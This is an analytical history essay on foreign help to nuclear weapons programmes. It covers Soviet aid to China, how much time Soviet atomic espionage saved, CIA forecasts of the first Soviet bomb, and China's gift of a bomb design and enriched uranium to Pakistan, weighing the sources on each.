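### What China had before Moscow refused

In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb. It broke that promise in 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960. China tested its own bomb in October 1964.

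China had already received a great deal of help by the time the Soviet advisers left, so its success doesn't show that a determined government can do without a supplier. Kroenig notes that the Soviet Union lent China key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan between 1958 and 1960, and trained Chinese technicians. The Institute for Science and International Security also describes the Russian assistance as extensive, and adds that China could work on every part of its bomb without interruption.

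So Moscow withheld the finished weapon after helping with fissile material, usually the harder of the two to get. China's first bomb used enriched uranium, so China could not test it until it had produced enough. In the earlier formula, Soviet help reduced M, the time for the material, but the refusal left China to work through D, the time for the design, on its own. Its designers had five years to do this while others finished the plants. A sample weapon in 1959 might therefore have saved little time, although it could have spared the designers some mistakes and made the government more confident that its bomb would work.

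China is good evidence that a country can build a nuclear weapon without a foreign design. But it did have other foreign help, so Kroenig reasonably counts it among his aided successes.

Soviet aid to China fits less neatly with Kroenig's account of why suppliers help. By that account, sharing an enemy in the United States should have made Moscow more willing to help, but being much stronger than China should have made it less willing. Kroenig says Moscow acted partly because it feared an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. That fear may explain some of the deliveries, but not the promise Moscow made in 1957, before the crisis.

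From the 1960s Egypt asked first the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive help. Both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb. Kroenig uses the case to show what happens to countries without a supplier, but his own list of sensitive nuclear help includes France helping Egypt with plutonium extraction in 1980. Egypt therefore belongs at least as much among the countries that received help and still did not succeed.

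### Countries that could have built a bomb

Japan received French help with plutonium extraction in 1971 and had more than enough industry to build a bomb, but it did not build one. Robichaud's argument that most capable countries decided against nuclear weapons explains this better than a lack of supply or skill does.

In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, while Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not. Kroenig lists China and Israel as having received sensitive assistance, but not India or South Africa. Japan is also on his list, though it never built a weapon. Eight countries are too few for statistics, but in this group outside help does not distinguish very well between the countries that built weapons and those that did not.

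Several things made the bomb less attractive. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that after India's test in 1974, the United States renewed its promises to defend allies that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union held back its own allies. Exporters tightened their rules, and the threat of sanctions or attack made secret programmes riskier. Dalton (2026) also credits alliances and international institutions with reducing demand, and mentions Italy and Sweden, which considered a bomb and gave up the idea. Montgomery thinks weak motivation kept Switzerland, Australia and West Germany from going beyond early exploration, and stopped Brazil and Argentina somewhat later, though he admits that motivation is hard to study.

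Kroenig's statistics do not rule this out. Countries with a long-standing rival were more likely to get the bomb in two of the three models that included rivals, and countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to in two of three. Kroenig calls this modest support for the role of demand. However, he treated ability and desire as separate influences that each raise the risk, even though a plutonium plant brings a government no closer to a bomb if it does not want one. A single average hides any difference between a country like Pakistan, where help may matter a great deal, and one like Japan, where it may hardly matter at all.

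The demand argument can also be overstated. Scott Sagan thinks people exaggerate how many countries could build a bomb quickly, because they look at general industry and experience with research reactors instead of the specific plants that make fissile material. Some countries that seem to have chosen restraint may also have lacked those plants. That lack could matter again if American allies stop trusting Washington to defend them. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that the next rush for nuclear weapons will come from those allies if the American-led order collapses. Allies that already have enrichment or plutonium plants would need much less from a supplier than those that would have to build them.

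## How much time the stolen American design saved the Soviet Union

Kroenig counts the Soviet Union as unaided, although its spies had obtained a detailed description of a working bomb. Russia opened many of its records in the 1990s, which gave historians unusually good access to the Soviet programme, but estimates of how much time the spies saved still range from six months to more than three years.

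### What reached Moscow, and when

Soviet physicists were working on chain reactions before any spy reported on them. Between 1939 and 1941, Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions under which a chain reaction would run steadily or explode. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, points out that the two men drew on an article by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch used the same article when they told the British government that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed. Physicists in the two countries followed much the same path until June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and the Soviet work all but stopped.

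The British government had a committee of six physicists, known as MAUD, check the claim. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb was possible, probably within two or three years. Britain shared the report with American scientists, and in October Vannevar Bush briefed President Roosevelt, who told him to explore the idea. A Soviet agent in London got a copy to Moscow that month, but nobody there acted on it. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, dates the first news from London to September.

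Holloway gives two reasons for the inaction. The German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that might be ready in three years was not urgent. And Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and its foreign intelligence, thought the London agents' material was too good and suspected a trap. A KGB officer later wrote that Beria feared the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based mainly on Russian publications, Shamberg (2001) writes that Stalin dismissed the early reports for the same reason.

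Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, first saw the MAUD report in late 1942, about a year after it arrived. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Stalin had by then approved a small research project, but in April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory still had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme. American scientists later said that the bomb's only secret was that it could be built. That news reached Moscow almost four years before Hiroshima, but it had little effect until the Americans used a bomb.

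The description of the plutonium bomb came from Los Alamos, where Fuchs worked from August 1944 to June 1946. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he had access to everything about the laboratory's work. He also passed on information about a method of enriching uranium, which he had worked on earlier in New York. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov, whom Shamberg quotes, wrote that Soviet scientists received the description of the bomb in the second half of 1945.

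At least three other people at Los Alamos were spying for Moscow. David Greenglass, an army machinist, testified that he had supplied a diagram of the bomb and sketches of the non-nuclear parts he worked on. The public learned about Theodore Hall, a junior physicist on the plutonium bomb, only in 1995, when the American government released Soviet cables its codebreakers had deciphered.

In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) used FBI files to identify the fourth spy as Oscar Seborer, an army technician trained in electrical engineering. He worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, left the United States in 1951 and ended up in Moscow. The FBI found out about him through Jack Childs, its informant among senior American communists. In 1955 a lawyer with links to Soviet intelligence wrote Childs a note saying that Seborer "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb",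 then burned the note.

A lawyer's remark ten years after the event is very weak evidence of what Seborer handed over. In *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*, Carr (2020), the Los Alamos laboratory's historian, used the laboratory's records to show that Seborer saw only a limited part of the project. He would have known a good deal about the electrical circuit that set off the bomb's explosives, and perhaps something about how crews assembled it, but Fuchs knew far more. Carr disagrees with the New York Times, which claimed in 2020 that Seborer had probably known more than the other three spies and had played a crucial part.

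Carr's evidence about Seborer's job shows only what he could have passed on. Eighteen years before anyone named Seborer publicly, Shamberg wrote that the Soviet designers had no intelligence on how to detonate the charge, which was close to Seborer's speciality. Seborer may not have passed on what he knew, it may never have reached the designers, or Shamberg's Russian sources may not have known about it. When Klehr and Haynes published their findings, they were still waiting for American files that might settle the matter, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*.

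### How Kurchatov used papers he could not show

All the intelligence went to Kurchatov, who could share parts of it with Khariton and a few others with special permission. He couldn't tell the rest of his scientists that it existed. Instead he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas at meetings and seminars, and his colleagues did the work themselves. Some of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. Holloway says that Kurchatov became famous for his scientific intuition, much of which came from the intelligence. Many of the bomb's builders learned only in the 1990s that they had followed an American design.

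This was an inefficient way to use a stolen design, because a physicist who had the answer but could not say where it came from had to let other people find it again. Kurchatov also worried that the papers might be fabrications meant to mislead Soviet scientists, so even those who knew about them had to check them. Khariton and Smirnov wrote that confirming the description of the American bomb was genuine took a large amount of calculation and experiment.

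The Soviets could sometimes ask their spies questions, which made up for a little of this but helped much less than having an experienced engineer in the workshop would have. Fuchs kept supplying information from Britain after the war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) includes a passage from his confession about a Soviet agent asking him in 1947 what he knew about "the tritium bomb". The wording surprised Fuchs because it suggested that Moscow had other sources.

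Even so, the papers helped with more than the design. Soviet physicists had no samples of plutonium during the war, so they could only guess at some of its properties. Holloway says that Fuchs told them about one they had not known of, which affects what kind of bomb can use plutonium. Without this, they might have spent time on a design that could not work. Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that the intelligence let his team skip many laborious stages of research.

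The intelligence was less useful for enriching uranium. The Joint Committee's staff noted that the United States had built three enrichment plants during the war, each using a different process, and that Fuchs knew the process that turned out to be best. They expected this to spare the Soviet Union some costly false leads. But according to Holloway, Soviet leaders were in such a hurry that they pursued every path anyway, as the Americans had. They still had trouble with enrichment and got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If they had got it sooner, he says, their first bomb would have been a simpler uranium weapon. Knowing which process worked was therefore not enough to get a plant running in time for the first test. This fits the tacit-knowledge view, although the shortage of uranium also held back enrichment.

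### Who decided to copy the American bomb

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design themselves because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. In the usual account, however, Beria, who had taken charge of the project, forced the scientists to copy it. According to Shamberg, Stalin and his aides did not believe that Soviet scientists could produce an original design and wanted them to use the American one.

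There is plenty of evidence that Beria distrusted the scientists. When the first experimental reactor started up in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure that it was running. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched a 1946 American test whether the two explosions looked the same. Project veterans told a story that he had listed who would be shot and who would be imprisoned if the bomb failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

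These accounts may both be true, since Stalin's aides could have wanted a copy while Khariton and Kurchatov reached the same conclusion for their own reasons. In 1992 Khariton was still defending the choice, and said that any other course would have been inadmissible at the time. He had a reason to present it as his own professional judgment, which is more flattering than having obeyed the secret police. But he also might have been shot if the test failed, which was reason enough to choose a design that had already worked, even without an order. On either account, the test in New Mexico gave a government that did not trust its own physicists a reason to trust the design.

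Soviet designers also had ideas for a better bomb, but Khariton and Smirnov wrote that the designers had to slow that work down to concentrate on copying the American one. Experiments on the Soviet design began in the spring of 1948, and the team tested it successfully in 1951. It was much lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful. Copying therefore brought the first Soviet explosion forward but may have delayed the weapon the designers would have preferred.

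### What the programme was waiting for in 1949

The Soviet Union began its crash programme without knowing where it would get enough uranium. In August 1945 it had some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and access to an old mine in Czechoslovakia that would not produce much. American troops had already removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany they were about to hand over. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany, and most of the early programme's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

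Official figures for 1951, which Holloway gives in rounded form, show how much of the effort went into finding and digging up ore.

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | More than 100,000 |
| Construction | More than 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and related work | About 100,000 |

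About half of these 600,000 people were looking for uranium or mining it. The weapon designers were a small part of the last group. These figures come from two years after the first test, when the programme was already making bombs in series, so the 1949 total may have been different.

The Soviet project's plutonium was late. Kurchatov at first promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria later had to tell Stalin that the project could not meet its dates. Holloway recalled in the interview that operators shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year because of problems. If he remembered correctly, the shutdown lost the project as much time as some people think the stolen design saved.

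But the design was late too. In June 1946 the government ordered Khariton's new weapons laboratory in Sarov to have experimental bombs ready by September 1947. The staff had to put up most of the buildings first, and the research groups began work only in the spring of 1947. In February 1948 ministers admitted that unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties had delayed the main components, and they moved the date for the plutonium bomb to March 1949. The designers had solved their last problems by January 1949 and spent the months until August on tests. They had needed more than three years after the description of the American design arrived, although they spent much of that time building and staffing the laboratory.

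Neither Shamberg nor Holloway says outright what determined the date of the test, but the bomb and its plutonium seem to have been ready at roughly the same time. The reactor had serious trouble and the design was essentially finished in January, which suggests that plutonium was the constraint, but the final tests also took until August. If the two were ready together, the design was on or very near the critical path even with the American papers, and a team without them would probably have had the plutonium before it had a finished design.

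It is hard to say how much time the stolen design saved, but a very rough calculation suggests less than a year. The Soviets' own design took about three years from the first experiments to a successful test. If the laboratory had worked on it from the start, in the spring of 1947, it would have been tested in the spring of 1950, less than a year after the actual test of the copy. Three years may be too short, because the designers could learn from the copy, or too long, because they had to put their own design aside for a while. The calculation also assumes that the plutonium would have arrived on time without any help from the spies.

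### Comparing the estimates

The best-known estimates differ in what they count as well as in how much time they give.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | Four named people, and the whole Soviet atomic programme | How far ahead the American project would have been with the same knowledge |
| Carnegie Quarterly on Holloway's book | A bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence | All intelligence about the American bomb | The strength of Soviet physics before the war and its later success with thermonuclear weapons |
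| Federation of American Scientists | About two years | All the Western scientists who spied | "Some estimates", which it does not name |
| Shamberg | A year | Use of the American design | Russian publications, many by people who took part |

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's range of six months to two years covers most of these estimates. Holloway's dates could mean a larger saving. A bomb between the start of 1951 and the end of 1952 would have come 16 to 40 months after the real one.

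The Joint Committee's staff explained their reasoning most fully. They asked what would have happened if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned from spies by the end of 1945, and judged that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. The method is sensible, but it measures the information's value to the Americans, who had a ready supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo. A country still searching for ore could not have made all of the same savings.

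The staff also had the wrong list of spies. They didn't know about Hall or Seborer, and they included Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, after the first Soviet bomb had exploded. They conceded that he might not have passed on anything before he fled. Their estimate was of the gain to the whole atomic programme, including its ability to build up a stockpile, which may differ from the time saved before the first test.

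Shamberg's figure is the smallest in the table, which makes sense because it covers only the design, not what Kurchatov learned about plutonium and enrichment. It and Holloway's figure could therefore both be right. Uranium from Germany also saved time. Soon after the German surrender, Khariton and another physicist tracked down a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it home. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said that this saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. In Russian accounts, then, one hidden store of uranium saved about as much time as the complete design of a working bomb. The two estimates give some idea of how the builders saw their problems, but they can't simply be added together because they concern different parts of the programme.

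The participants also had reasons to argue for higher or lower figures. In the 1990s the retired intelligence officers Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov claimed most of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton was shocked and replied in the newspapers. He admitted that the first bomb was a copy and called the spies' contribution outstanding, but he also endorsed a statement that intelligence had played a subsidiary part. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, told The New York Times that spying had kept the scientists away from false leads and helped them much more than they were willing to acknowledge.

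### Why nobody can check the figure

None of these estimates can be checked, because the surviving records can't show when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without its spies. The programme never had a period without intelligence that could serve as a comparison. Kurchatov had read the MAUD report before his laboratory existed, and the stolen ideas influenced which experiments he ordered from the beginning. Because he hid where those ideas came from, most of his scientists could not later say which of their own steps had started with a spy. Even a complete archive of what Moscow received would not show how long Soviet scientists would have taken to find each idea themselves.

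It is also unclear how much of the spying to remove from the comparison. If the Soviets had lacked only the description of the bomb, they would still have known about plutonium and had a large head start. Without any spying, Stalin might not have approved a project in 1942, and Kurchatov might have had no laboratory to expand after Hiroshima. But the project was so small until August 1945 that this might not have mattered much.

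The hydrogen bomb provides a rough comparison. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas about a thermonuclear weapon, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study one. Zeldovich's group saw the papers from Fuchs, but the group under the physicist Igor Tamm did not. Andrei Sakharov, a junior member of Tamm's group, came up with a different idea, and Holloway knows of no evidence that intelligence played any part in it. The Soviet Union tested his design first, in 1953. This suggests that Soviet physicists could do original weapons work quickly, and that a stolen idea is not always the best one to follow. But it doesn't carry over directly to the first atomic bomb, because the 1948 papers described something the Americans had not yet built, while the 1945 design had already worked.

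### Why the CIA expected the bomb in 1953

Before the test, American analysts badly misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts through the declassified reports. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that one could appear before 1953. By July 1948 they put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. They repeated this estimate in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

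Soviet security was so tight that the analysts had very little direct information, so they concentrated on uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed that the Soviet Union had little good ore. The United States and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere, and Western export controls covered the equipment for processing ore. The CIA concluded that the shortage cancelled out whatever the Soviet Union had gained from spies or captured German scientists. British intelligence also based its estimate mainly on uranium supply, though it expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

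The analysts' argument about the critical path was sound, but they were wrong about the uranium. By 1946 the Soviet Union was mining lower-grade but usable ore in the Urals, which Western intelligence knew nothing about.

American intelligence did have a clue to the scale of the Soviet program. In late 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was making large amounts of purified calcium, which is used to produce uranium metal. By January 1947 the works was sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made three to five tons a year. A source there later supplied shipping papers showing that some of the calcium went to a Soviet uranium plant. CIA analysts calculated that the shipments could produce enough uranium metal for two large plutonium reactors, but they set the result aside because it required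 more uranium than they believed the Soviet Union had.

Steury offers several explanations. Many of the analysts were scientists who trusted geological data more than reports from agents. An agency scientist from those years blamed hubris. The office was also busy with Berlin and the Italian elections, and none of its roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

Steury also faults the analysts for using the American project as their timetable, because that timetable made no allowance for stolen information or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. The dates suggest that the timetable was a little better than he allows. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had, at best, just reached the point the Americans had reached in December 1942, when their first reactor started. The first American test came about 31 months after that, so the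 analysts added the same interval to June 1947 and gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. But the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946. Adding 31 months to that date gives July 1949, one month before the actual test.

The Soviet Union took about as long to get from its first reactor to its first explosion with the American design as the United States had taken without it, though the close match may be partly luck. The similar times can be used to argue that the design was worth little. They can also support the view that it was worth a lot, since a country with ruined cities and poor ore should have taken much longer, and espionage could be part of the reason it didn't.

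## What China gave Pakistan beyond drawings

Soviet scientists had to check that the papers from their spies were genuine, but Pakistan's bomb-makers had less reason to doubt their design because it came from the government that had exploded it. A.Q. Khan wrote that China also gave Pakistan enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs. Lecture notes that later turned up in Libya suggest that Chinese weapon scientists explained the design in person. In return, Pakistan gave China centrifuge technology that Khan had taken from Europe.

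### The bargain as Khan described it

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Khan, who was working for a Dutch centrifuge manufacturer, offered his services to Prime Minister Bhutto. The fullest account of Pakistan's dealings with China comes from Khan's private writings, which the Washington Post described in November 2009. The USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009) reprinted the article.

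In Khan's telling, Bhutto and Mao Zedong set the terms in mid-1976. Mao died that September, and Khan and two other Pakistani officials worked out the details when they went to Beijing for the funeral. Khan told three senior Chinese weapons officials how European centrifuges could speed up China's lagging uranium enrichment. Pakistani engineers then helped build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in central China. Khan wrote in *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife* that Pakistan sent 135 planeloads of equipment and that teams from each country stayed in the other for weeks at a time.

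China sent Pakistan 15 tons of uranium gas for centrifuges, a third of it slightly enriched. In mid-1982 Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, feared that Israel or India would attack the country's nuclear sites, so he sent Khan and a general to Beijing to borrow enough weapon-grade uranium for a few bombs. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping agreed, and a Pakistani military aircraft collected 50 kilograms of the uranium from Urumqi in western China, along with drawings of a bomb. Khan wrote that Pakistan stored the uranium until 1985, by which time it had made a few bombs from uranium of its own. Pakistan then asked whether China wanted the loan back, and China replied that it was now a gift in thanks for Pakistan's help.

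Khan's papers date the flight to 1982, while some later histories date it to 1981 and connect Zia's request with Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor that June. The design may have arrived before the uranium. *CIA in 1970s knew about Sino-Pak nuclear cooperation*, a Deccan Chronicle news report on a later release of American documents, says the CIA knew about Chinese design help by the late 1970s. That probably overstates what the agency knew. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) found that in December 1979 the CIA had no hard evidence and called the extent of the cooperation uncertain.

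China and Pakistan both regarded India as an enemy, so China's help fits Kroenig's theory that states help the enemies of their enemies. China's sales to India fit the theory less well. *Bombs from Beijing* (1991), a Wisconsin Project report on Chinese nuclear exports, reports that between 1982 and 1987 China sold India at least 130 tons of heavy water, which certain reactors need, through a German broker who bribed his Chinese partners. The sales let India run reactors without international inspection. Either China's leaders cared less about India's programme than the theory implies, or they did not control everything their exporters did.

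### Which parts of the story are well supported

Khan wrote the letter to his wife in December 2003, when Pakistan's government was turning against him over his network's shipments to Libya. He thought the government would make him a scapegoat, so he had a strong reason to show that generals and prime ministers had approved his foreign dealings. He told his wife to give the details to Simon Henderson, a former Financial Times journalist, who published excerpts in September 2009 and later gave copies to the Post. The Post confirmed that the papers were genuine and supported much of their content through interviews, but some of the letter's claims could still be false.

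Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, checked one of those claims in Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011). Khan had repeated a North Korean official's story that Russia gave North Korea 200 kilograms of plutonium in the mid-1950s. Lewis calculated that this would have been about two-thirds of Soviet production in 1955, and histories based on Soviet archives contain no hint of such a transfer. He concluded that Khan would say almost anything to avoid responsibility.

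Khan's story about China is more credible because he says he took part in it and because it does not flatter him. Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan Documents Suggest Pakistan Spread Nuclear Weapon Technology* quotes his boast that Pakistan could never have become a nuclear power without him. Someone who believed that had little reason to invent a gift of finished bomb material, but he did have a reason to play down its importance. His claim that the uranium sat in storage while his laboratory made its own is therefore less credible than his claim that China sent it.

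Other evidence supports some of Khan's account. A secret American intelligence estimate of January 1983 refers to China's verbal consent in 1974 to help Pakistan, and to a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology. As Burr explains, the CIA did not release this material until 2013, so Khan could not have copied the 1976 date from it. The analysts also said China might have supplied a fairly comprehensive package of "proven" design information.

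The claims in other declassified papers are more cautious. A State Department paper of June 1983, in a collection from the National Security Archive (2004), concludes that China had helped Pakistan produce fissile material and had "possibly" helped with weapon design. The released text of these documents doesn't mention the 50 kilograms, but censors removed large parts of them, so the omission is not good evidence against the gift.

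Twelve years before Khan wrote to his wife, American officials anonymously told the Wisconsin Project that China had given Pakistan a complete, tested bomb design and enough weapon-grade uranium to fuel it. The organisation was campaigning for trade penalties against China at the time. But Fred McGoldrick, a State Department official who worked on the issue, later told the Post under his own name that Washington had learned of both transfers in the 1980s. Other officials told the newspaper that particles on nuclear-related materials from Pakistan carried signatures of the Chinese bomb programme.

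*The Nuclear Express*, by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, gives a similar account of Chinese help. Reed had designed weapons at Livermore, and Stillman had run an intelligence office at Los Alamos. Their experience helps them judge whether one bomb resembles another, but not what Mao promised Bhutto.

China has denied for decades that it helped any country get the bomb, though in 2009 its foreign ministry declined to address Khan's specific claims. Pakistan's foreign office dismissed the Post's article as "baseless", according to The Hindu. Deccan Herald's *Mush US stooge, says Q* (2009) reported that Khan confirmed the article to a Pakistani newspaper a few days later. These statements are weak evidence, since both governments had reason to deny the deal and Khan was only repeating his earlier claims.

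China therefore almost certainly gave Pakistan a weapon design. It very likely gave uranium too, though the public evidence for this is mostly what people said years later. The claims that the uranium was first a loan and that the two countries reached an agreement at Mao's funeral rest almost entirely on Khan's word.

### Teachers as well as papers

The best evidence of how the design travelled comes from documents that Libya bought from the Khan network. According to a journal article by David Albright and Corey Hinderstein, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya*, the documents include handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, with dates and the lecturers' names. Pakistan seems to have received the information in China in the early 1980s. The warhead appears to be one that China had tested on a missile. This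 fits a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005), which traces Khan's blueprints to the bomb in China's fourth nuclear test, in 1966.

Notes taken at the time for the writer's own use are more trustworthy than a letter written two decades later by a man in trouble. The notes also make theft an unlikely explanation, because several Chinese experts are unlikely to have lectured foreigners on a warhead without senior approval.

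At a lecture, Pakistani scientists could ask why the designers had chosen one approach over another, or what would happen if a part was made slightly wrong. Khan had no such help with the plans he took from Urenco.

But the notes don't show that anyone worked beside a Chinese machinist, so they are not evidence that Pakistan also gained the skill to make the parts.

Visits by Chinese scientists are weaker evidence that China taught Pakistan. The Wisconsin Project reported that in 1984 observers saw Chinese scientists at Kahuta, the site of Khan's enrichment plant, helping Pakistan produce weapon-grade uranium. Khan wrote that Chinese experts came there regularly to learn how his centrifuges worked. Both accounts may be right, but an observer who saw only a Chinese team at the plant could not easily tell whether the visitors were teaching or learning.

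### Which needs the transfer met

China supplied a complete design, but Pakistan may already have been working on its own. In *Nuclear Proliferation Today*, Spector (1984) reported that Pakistan had probably been doing so since at least 1981, and that it was said to be preparing a test site that year. If so, the Chinese drawings would have replaced or improved Pakistan's design.

The help with fissile material was much more unusual. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists told the Post that he knew of no other case in which a nuclear power gave a country without the bomb highly enriched uranium for military use. The Soviet Union had helped China with enrichment but left it to finish and run the plant itself, work that a country doesn't need to do if it is given uranium already enriched. Khan also wrote that China helped his rivals at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission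 set up a plant to make uranium gas, a plutonium reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium.

The transfer met only part of Pakistan's need for trained people. China could teach Pakistani scientists how its bomb worked, but Pakistan had to find and train the workers who would make and assemble the parts.

China's help may have mattered most for Pakistan's confidence that its weapon would work. According to the 1983 estimate, quoted in Rediff (2013), Pakistan could develop a weapon without Chinese help, but Chinese design and test data "might be crucial" to its confidence in an untested weapon. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States waived its sanctions on Pakistan as long as Pakistan did not test a bomb. Pakistan would therefore have risked American aid by exploding a device to check the design, as the Soviet Union had done with its copy of the American bomb.

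According to the Wisconsin Project, experts at American weapons laboratories concluded that the Chinese design would work every time, even with small manufacturing errors. If they were right, a less experienced workshop could expect to succeed with it, and would need less tacit knowledge than for a more demanding weapon.

The bomb design that Soviet spies stole had also been tested, but its designers were not there to correct Soviet mistakes, and the spies could not have brought enough plutonium for a bomb.

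Drawings also differ from uranium in that they can be reused. Pakistan could build any number of bombs from the drawings and still pass the drawings on, as Khan's network later did. The 50 kilograms of uranium would make only two bombs, and Pakistan would have to produce its own uranium for any more. A gift of material can therefore give a country its first bombs early, but it can't support a growing arsenal.

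### Two laboratories and several dates

Two organisations in Pakistan competed to build the bomb. Munir Khan, who was not related to A.Q. Khan, ran the Atomic Energy Commission. A.Q. Khan worked under him briefly, but they fell out, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave A.Q. Khan control of uranium enrichment and a direct line to the prime minister. Both organisations later worked on weapons. Albright and Hinderstein thought the people who took the lecture notes worked for A.Q. Khan, because the notes contain gibes at Munir Khan's programme.

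If the Chinese design went mainly to Khan's laboratory, Pakistan did not get the full benefit of it. The commission's designers would have had to continue on their own, possibly solving problems that the Chinese lecturers had already explained to Khan's team. The rivalry was not necessarily a waste, since having two teams can protect a programme if either one fails. But it makes China's contribution harder to judge, because the bomb Pakistan eventually relied on may have come from the team that received less Chinese help.

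Pakistan took years to turn the drawings into a weapon. According to the Wisconsin Project, from mid-1985 Pakistan made parts to the Chinese specifications, tested them one by one, and then tested the whole design with a dummy core in place of the uranium. A.Q. Khan gave earlier dates. He told Pakistani television in 2009 that his plant had reached weapon-grade enrichment by early 1983 and that he had written to Zia in December 1984 that a bomb was ready (Aftergood 2009, *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*).

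| Source | What Pakistan had, and when |
|---|---|
| Khan on television, in Aftergood | A bomb ready in December 1984, which it could explode at a week's notice |
| Khan's papers, in the Post | A few bombs by 1985, made from Pakistan's own uranium |
| Wisconsin Project | Parts in production and testing from mid-1985 |
| Burr | Barely one weapon in 1987, and none that a fighter jet could deliver until 1995 |
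| Kroenig | A first weapon in about 1990 |

Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as having a bomb. Finished parts, an assembled device and a weapon that a pilot can drop could easily have come years apart. Khan also had a rival to beat, so he may have told Zia that his bomb was ready as soon as the claim was plausible. Burr's dates are more credible than Khan's because Burr had no stake in the answer, though he gives them only in passing.

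Even Khan's dates leave more than two years between the Chinese delivery and the first bomb. If the design and the uranium both arrived in 1982, Pakistan had both things the earlier formula counts, so D and M were close to zero for its first two bombs. But it had no bomb until December 1984 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 1987. The formula omits the time needed to make and assemble the parts, which may have been Pakistan's slowest task.

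This is some of the best evidence for the tacit-knowledge view, because Pakistan, unlike the Soviet Union and Britain, already had fissile material while it was learning to build a bomb.

But politics may also have caused some of the delay. Pakistan had borrowed the uranium and might have had to return it. From 1985, American law allowed aid only if the president certified that Pakistan had not assembled a nuclear device, which gave Pakistan a reason to keep the parts separate. The two to five years are therefore closer to an upper limit on how long the work took than a measurement of it.

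The dates also show that a design can leave a lot unsolved. China had already put its warhead on a missile, but Pakistan did not have a weapon its own aircraft could deliver until more than a decade after it received the drawings.

### The claim of a test in China

Reed and Stillman claim that China exploded a Pakistani bomb at its Lop Nor test site on 26 May 1990. If so, Pakistan had much more reason to trust its bomb than a 1966 Chinese test could provide, because the explosion would have tested Pakistan's workmanship as well as the design.

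The two men rely partly on conversations with Chinese weapon scientists, which outsiders can't check. They also point to Pakistan's response in 1998, when it held its first announced tests about two weeks after India's. They think a government would not have moved so fast unless it already knew its bomb worked.

Pakistan could have responded within weeks even if it had never exploded a bomb before. If Spector was right, it had been preparing a test site since 1981. It had also tested a complete device without uranium, and it had a design that American experts considered very reliable.

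The Wisconsin Project provides some support for the supposed test, because it mentioned reports from 1989 that China was preparing a site at Lop Nor for a Pakistani bomb. These reports came before the supposed test, so Reed and Stillman could not have inspired them. But they described only preparations, and the Wisconsin Project did not mention an explosion when it published its report in the spring of 1991, almost a year after the test supposedly took place.

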